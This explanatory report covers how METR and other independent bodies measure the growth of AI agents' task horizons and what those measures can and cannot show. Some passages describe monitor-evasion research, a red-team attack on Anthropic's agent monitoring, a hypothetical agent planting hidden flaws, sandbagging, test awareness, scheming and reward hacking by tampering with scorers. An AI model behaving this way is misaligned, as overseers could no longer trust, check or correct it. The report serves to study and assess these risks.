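# How fast frontier AI agents are improving, and whether independent assessments keep pace

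## AI agents and the bodies that test them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few other companies build the frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given date, and each year their agents finish longer and harder tasks. A handful of independent organisations test the models or review developers' safety claims, and publish some of their findings. Governments and the companies draw on those findings when they decide what safeguards a model needs, so it matters whether these organisations can keep up as agents improve.

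### From instruction to result

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In an AI agent, a program around the model carries out the actions that the model requests. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why the monthly sales report counts some orders twice, and to fix it. The program passes this instruction to the model with a list of tools the model may call, such as reading a file, changing a file or running a command. The model requests a list of the project's files. The program carries out the request and adds the output to the model's input, and the model responds with its next request. In this way the model opens the code for the report, runs it on last month's data and gets 1,204 orders where the database holds 1,187. The code counts payments, and seventeen customers paid in two instalments. The model writes a short test that reproduces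 the fault, rewrites the query to count orders, and runs all the project's tests. One fails because another page relied on the old query. The model reads the error message, gives that page its own query and runs the tests again. When they pass, it writes two sentences about what it changed and stops. A chatbot would have suggested some code, and the programmer would have had to run it and deal with any failures.

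METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI agents on tasks including debugging code, setting up servers and training small AI models, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article from April 2026 published in The Star. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long such a task can be, in the hours a human expert would need, before an agent becomes more likely to fail than to succeed.

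An agent's result depends on more than the model. Without the tool that runs commands, the model in the shop would never have seen its test fail, and with a tight limit on steps it might have stopped halfway. Elicitation means choosing tools, prompts and a computing budget so that a test shows what a model can do. A success shows that the model can do the task (unless it cheated), while a failure may only show that the tester chose these badly. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, made this point about hacking tests in July 2026. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute told developers and policymakers to read any estimate of cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it, and added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

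### Public and internal models

Anyone with an account can test a public model. An internal model is one that a company uses but has not released, so outsiders can test it only if the company gives them access.

Assessors want access to models inside AI companies because a company can use a new model for its own coding and research before any customer sees it. An agent could then do damage inside the company even if the model is never released. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered this internal use. METR's *Why donate?* describes the report as a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer.

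Problems may also start before a model is finished. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argued in September 2026 that tests of the final version could not have caught a recent hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes giving assessors access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research sells evaluations and stands to gain from deeper access, but its argument holds regardless, because testing a finished model cannot show what earlier versions did.

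Such access requires secrecy. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, according to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a codename. The rule also covers the model's abilities, the timing of the tests and the developer's name. The public therefore cannot know about such a test while it is going on.

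### Capability, propensity and risk

Testing an AI agent can mean assessing its capability, its propensity or the risk it poses. Capability is what the agent can do, such as repair the sales report. An agent that can repair the report can also make the project's tests pass by deleting the one that fails, and propensity is whether it tends to do so when nobody is looking. Risk is the harm that could follow, given the checks between the agent's work and the customers. METR arranged the findings of the Frontier Risk Report in a similar way, under the headings means, motive and opportunity, which come from criminal investigation.

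An example with invented figures shows how capability and risk can change separately. A company lets an agent edit the code that runs its servers, and worries that the agent might slip in a hidden flaw. Let *p* be the share of jobs on which the agent tries this, *c* the share of tries that produce a working flaw, and *d* the share of working flaws that the company's checks catch. The share of all jobs on which a harmful flaw gets through is then *p* × *c* × (1 − *d*). In spring, *c* is 5% and an automatic check catches half of the working flaws, so 25 flaws reach the servers for every 1,000 tries. In autumn the company moves to a stronger model, for which *c* is 20%, but it also adds a second AI that monitors the agent's reasoning and a human who reviews each change. Together the checks catch 95%, so 10 flaws per 1,000 tries get through. Capability has quadrupled, but risk per try has fallen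 by more than half. A month later the company drops the human review because it is a bottleneck, and *d* falls to 60%. Now 80 flaws per 1,000 tries get through, although the model's capability hasn't changed.

All of this assumes that *p* stays constant. If the stronger model almost never tries to plant a flaw, the risk is small no matter how good it would be at planting one. If training has made it more inclined to try, good checks may not be enough.

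The real quantities depend on one another, which is the main reason to worry about capability. METR measures something close to *c* and *d* by giving a model an ordinary assignment and a hidden one while a separate AI monitor watches. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), models with longer time horizons were better at both monitoring and evading monitors. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did very well on tasks that required reasoning, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for getting past the monitor. That is encouraging, but it depends on a habit of 2025 models. METR also reported that a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) could learn to fool a monitor perhaps 25 times its size when researchers trained it against that monitor. A check that works against this year's agent may therefore work less well against next year's,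 so a company that wants risk to stay flat has to keep improving its checks.

Estimates of risk can change even when the models do not. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. The finding gave anyone who had trusted the monitoring a reason to reassess the risk, though the agents' capabilities had not changed. Because such safeguards depend on the company as well as the model, it makes sense that METR decided in late 2025 to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company, and not only for each model.

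Propensity is the hardest of the three to assess. Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result, and some can do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere if the model knew it was a test.

### The assessors

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 and had about 30 staff in April 2026. It studies what agents can do, whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Donors fund it, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and it has a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier ones. It does accept free tokens, the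 units of text by which companies meter model use, from AI companies, and it discloses this. The tokens are a considerable gift if the most informative tests are the expensive ones. METR depends entirely on developers for access to their internal models.

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell run it and signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. It is the best funded of the public bodies. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists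 its main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Developers do not fund the institute, but they work closely with it and give it models to test before release.

Its American counterpart, originally the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since been renamed again, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. The centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for dangers to national security such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and compares American systems with foreign ones.

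The US centre is in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House was also bringing the centre closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared for the independence of the centre's findings, while others thought the move might bring more prominence and money. Some public work continues, and NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Earlier in 2026, the centre also assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and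 GLM-5.2. It could do so without permission because their makers had put the weights, the numbers that make up the model, online for anyone to download. The centre needs an American company's agreement to test its unreleased models.

Apollo Research works mostly on propensity because it looks for scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* defines as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. Its business model is nearly the opposite of METR's. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the result. In January 2026 it changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) also announced investors, a product for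 monitoring coding agents, and board seats for directors charged with putting the mission first. Philanthropy still funds part of the research. Apollo Research ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025, so it depends on them for access and, in part, for income. Its rules address the risk of being paid for favorable results, but they cannot remove its interest in keeping its clients.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that compiles statistics on AI more than it inspects AI systems. It tracks the computing power, data centres and benchmark scores behind AI progress, and built FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, nearly half in October 2026. According to the same page, Epoch AI has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and keeps part of its funds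 in semiconductor and AI stocks. It insists on editorial independence over what it publishes. Because much of its work uses public data and released models, it can do without special access more easily than the other four.

The AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and Epoch AI worked with METR on a software benchmark in 2025, so when two of these bodies agree, it is worth checking whether they used the same tests.

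### What a finding describes

Outside evaluators are likely to find access harder to get. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, warned that they already faced significant limits and that tighter security at the companies would add to them. Even with perfect access, an evaluation would cover a system at only one point in time. The AI Security Institute has described an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system, and thought the science too young for such evaluations to certify that anything is safe. Reviews can also be narrow in scope. A METR review in March 2026 covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and another in May covered one section of a risk report that Anthropic had dated February.

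Readers also cannot assume that an old result still holds, because each assessment covers particular models and safeguards over a fixed period, and developers change both before the next assessment begins. The AI Security Institute said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

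## How the length of task an agent can do is measured

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent's predicted success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results. METR uses human time because ordinary test scores cannot compare models that are far apart in ability. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, would score zero on a test that is hard for a current model, and every current model would get full marks on a test that GPT-2 could partly pass. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure with an estimate of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a frontier model. The paper's current version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives estimates from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes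 for OpenAI's o3.

### Timing people and running agents

The original suite had 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a small program for the command line) from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples alone. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. Code scores each result automatically. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, by accident or on purpose. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that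 take eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it in the same computing environment as the agents. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, where the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean is suitable because people's times differ by multiples. For a few machine-learning research tasks, everyone instead gets eight hours to score as high as possible, and an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who spent about that long.

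METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates how long a task takes, though people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a minute. Kwa and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that many failures had little to do with how hard the task was. Some people lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme gave everyone a reason to abandon a task early for one where they expected to earn more. Still, leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR estimates the time for tasks that nobody succeeded at or tried. In the enlarged suite, it had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

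According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing an agent begins with elicitation, in which testers try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose the program that will run it in a loop, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main suite, up to a limit on time and tokens, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task.

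An agent can sometimes get full marks without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the code that scores it, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The testers also check that the agent had enough tokens.

### From runs to a horizon

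Each run now counts as a success or a failure. Some tasks closely resemble one another (the suite has several crossword puzzles of different sizes, for example), so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of sixteen tasks then counts for as much as four unrelated ones. For each agent, METR fits this curve:

predicted success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

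Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. The fitting program finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the agent's actual results most likely. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty.

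OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is a useful example, though newer models have long since overtaken it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures of 137 minutes for its 50% horizon and 25 minutes for its 80% horizon. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so *b* × log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The ratio 137/25 is 2.45 doublings, so *b* is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.57. An eight-hour (480-minute) task is 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so the odds of success are exp(−0.57 × 1.81), or about 0.36 to one, a 26% chance. The same curve gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task.

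METR fits a logistic curve with only two parameters to each agent's results, so the 80% horizon is not measured separately from the 50% horizon, and results at one end of the curve affect the other. Alexander Barry demonstrated this in a March 2026 analysis for METR by changing every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Including them therefore flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a model near the top of the suite's range of task lengths.

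METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than this interval suggests, because a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the trend than in any one point on it.

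### What the horizon is mistaken for

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans four hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they look things up less and often write code in one go. An agent could also run all night solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems without having a long horizon, because METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The long tasks METR has in mind are harder to divide. A typical one is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

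The horizon also does not measure the share of jobs an agent could do. METR's contractors have as little context for each task as a new employee would, while most people at work know their projects well. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on real repairs to METR's own code. On the four repairs with times for both groups, contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. By those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, though four repairs are a very small sample.

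The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In METR (2026), published in January, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, listed several limits of the measure. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived images poorly. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making actual coffee at about two minutes.

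A 50% success rate is also a low standard of reliability. Kwa pointed out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and in the 2025 paper 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each band of lengths, with well under 1% of the tasks containing errors. Otherwise, a few broken tasks could keep every model below 99% and make all their horizons zero.

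An agent's 50% success rate can come largely from tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome, while METR's standard model, which assumes that runs are independent, would predict about 60%. Retrying a failed task therefore often doesn't help, and an agent that has solved a task once will probably solve it again.

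This makes agents more consistent than the curve alone suggests. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for GPT-5 and its runs were independent, a task would have to be nearly eight times shorter than the ordinary horizon for GPT-5 to have a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data that found an average ratio between these two lengths of only about 2.3 across models.

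Zhao proved that the curve also cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task. Toby Ord observed in 2025 that a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human fitted METR's data well, and later analyses suggested that the risk falls as the work goes on. But even if the risk is constant within each task, averaging over easy and hard tasks will make it appear to fall, and a risk that rises within each task can produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, using an artificial task in which each step could be checked. When the task had twice as many steps, the models did worse even on the early steps that the shorter and longer versions shared.

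METR's data are poorly suited to comparing agents with people on the same terms. The contractors' own 50% horizon is only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an agent is more reliable than the contractors, and finds much faster growth, with a doubling every 1.9 months. But this measure counts people who quit early for a better-paid task as unreliable, so the result depends partly on how METR paid them.

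### How firm the numbers are

The method assumes that the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. It is quite a good guide overall, and in the 2025 paper the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. But METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems using item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. They also replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

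Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. A model that went from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one had therefore improved much less than a model that went from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons rose tenfold. One reason may be that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes in METR's recordings spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which has little to do with how hard the task itself is.

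The flexible curve also predicted results better than the straight line on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy scores. They fitted it to about four fifths of the task families, checked it against the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every family. The gain came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly of GPT-4's generation. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest models, so the finding changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that does not involve minutes. After rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of time. They warn that difficulty could level off again, or rise more steeply, among tasks longer than the 30 hours that METR's suite then covered.

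The human times are rough. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) estimates how this uncertainty affects the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is less affected because if every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be twice too long as well, and the horizons would still double just as often. The trend also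 matters more for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon of OpenAI's o1 would delay the predicted arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while halving the pace of growth would delay it by 4.8 years.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it would change the trend. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. If so, the hard tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and progress has been faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related worry about the long tasks that nobody has timed. If METR consistently overestimates or underestimates how long they take, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

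The horizons measured for the strongest models may be too high or too low. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. But random error in the human times inflates the top horizons, because the tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Barry's rough correction for this lowered the top horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0 to 60%. Horizons also depend on the shape of the curve, and for Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

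Estimates of the 80% horizon are even less certain. In Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or to the average over all tasks of the same length. Four of Moss's models also fitted the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Barry thought the choice of tasks mattered more than any of these statistical choices. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range of the best 2025 models, and that their topics were public. A developer could therefore have raised its score, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems. One reply argued that a few noisy points do little damage to a six-year trend, which is fair, but they do affect the ranking of the latest models.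 When Barry removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores legitimate.

Kwa's advice is to ignore small differences, such as whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

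### Tidy tasks and messy work

Critics also object that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026, Nathan Witkin argued that the tasks were unrealistic, that even the 80% horizons were easy to overinterpret, and that the chart had won over experts with a "sheen of rigor." METR concedes much of the criticism of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that the agents never have to deal with other agents, rarely have to ration a scarce resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake. The environment changes little unless the agent changes it, and the success criteria have to be clear enough for a program to check. For example, the agent that speeds up the trading program has to keep the program's functions intact, but it does not have to find out which of them the traders still use or persuade anyone that the change is safe.

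METR's reply is that agents improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, even though they did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. Kwa and colleagues measured messiness by scoring the tasks longer than a minute on 16 features that make real work messy, such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. The result is good evidence that agents were not improving only on the tidiest problems. It is limited evidence about messy work, though, because even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically, and the models dated from no later than early 2025. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

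The repairs to METR's own code were a more realistic test, because the people who maintained the code judged the results. The easiest repair, adding simple comments to ten files, took the maintainers less than five minutes. The three models made a total of 30 attempts at it and never fully succeeded. Their knowledge of the tools and techniques was good, often better than the contractors', but they had difficulty with the wider context of a real project. The test covered only five repairs and three models from 2024, so it could show that this gap existed but not whether it was closing.

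METR has since found a similar gap in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. According to a review on emptysqua.re, maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the automated tests, because the code breaks something else, ignores the project's conventions or doesn't really fix the bug. The reviewer adds that maintainers rarely accept human contributors' first attempts either, and that the models might succeed after some discussion. That seems right, but the discussion would take maintainers' time, which the horizon doesn't include.

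METR has also applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential growth, though the length of task agents can do differs greatly between fields. In a response on Transformer, Witkin objected that many of the human completion times in those tests were guesses, that the tasks were no more realistic, and that AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. If the tests share the same faults, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

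Kwa accepts part of the point about training. Developers can turn any task that a program can score into training material, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' abilities unless it is more realistic than what the companies train on, which Kwa thinks is hard. Kwa also cannot explain why OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a reasonable guide to how long the work takes.

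The critics have therefore shown that a horizon in hours overstates what an agent can do in an ordinary job, and METR does not dispute this. They have also shown that the growth METR measured may not carry over to work that nobody can score automatically, but they haven't shown that the growth is unreal.

METR has begun to test such work directly. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements that include tasks requiring judgement. One task asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Another asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more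 creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Because no model produced a useful design, the design task cannot yet show how fast models are improving at such work.

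## How fast agent capabilities have grown

METR's data show how fast agents are improving on tasks that a program can score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR describes this growth by its doubling time, which is how long the longest measured horizon takes to double.

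### Converting doubling times

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a year holds 12/*d* doublings, and the horizon grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, compared with 8 if it doubles every four months and 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach about 11 hours at the seven-month rate and about 100 hours at the 3.6-month rate.

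If the horizon grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂ in *m* months, the doubling time is *m* / log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. That is a 5.3-fold increase, or 2.4 doublings, so the doubling time was about 3.7 months. Errors in both measured horizons affect a two-model estimate, so METR fits a trend line to all the models that set a record when they came out.

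### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR first estimated that agents' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth already seemed to be speeding up. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible doubling time of four months in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, that estimate rested on only six data points. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

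In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the trend with an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The result depended heavily on the starting year. From 2019, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as with the old suite, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. From 2023 it was 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), and from 2024 it was 89 days. These doubling times correspond to growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 per year.

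The choice of tasks also affected the estimated growth rate. METR's old task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and switching to the new suite shortened that by a fifth, although no model had improved. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is probably distributed slightly differently, and considers the new suite better overall.

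Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and the doubling time since 2023 fell to 123 days, according to *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog. Press reports often round this figure to "four months" and wrongly attribute it to METR's original chart.

The newest figure is 3.6 months, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes from The Information's coverage of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. The update covered public models, and recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America reported that the update used a new collection of tasks, some far longer than any in the old suite.

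The doubling times of seven, four and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they are not measurements of the same thing. The 3.6-month doubling time, about 110 days, is shorter than METR's January estimate for the period since 2023 but longer than its estimate for the period since 2024.

Comparing separate periods is a better way to look for acceleration. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in February 2019, and GPT-4 reached three and a half minutes 49 months later. That is 6.7 doublings, or one every 7.3 months. The horizon then doubled every 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are rough because each rests on two models, but they suggest that growth sped up to roughly its present pace by 2025 and has neither slowed nor accelerated much since.

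There is little evidence for the months between February and November 2026. In June, METR (2026) reported running Claude Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. Without an upper limit, the results could not rule out a faster advance, so METR's judgement had to rest partly on the small amount of further evidence that Anthropic shared.

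*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that the recent pace depends on developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. Once this training takes up a large share of their computing budgets, developers can no longer increase it so quickly. As of November, METR's figures did not show a slowdown.

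Results on other tests fit the idea that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so supply the reward. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models and could easily have missed one. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Another possible cause is that AI now speeds up AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined at one company.

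### Differences between companies

The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures come from METR's January 2026 release, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A dash means there was no figure for that suite.

| Company | Model | Released | Original suite (170 tasks) | Enlarged suite (228 tasks) |
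|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
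| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 114 (56–215) | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 720 (320–3,960) |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | – |

Google is missing because METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its interactive chart only in February 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. METR has also measured models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

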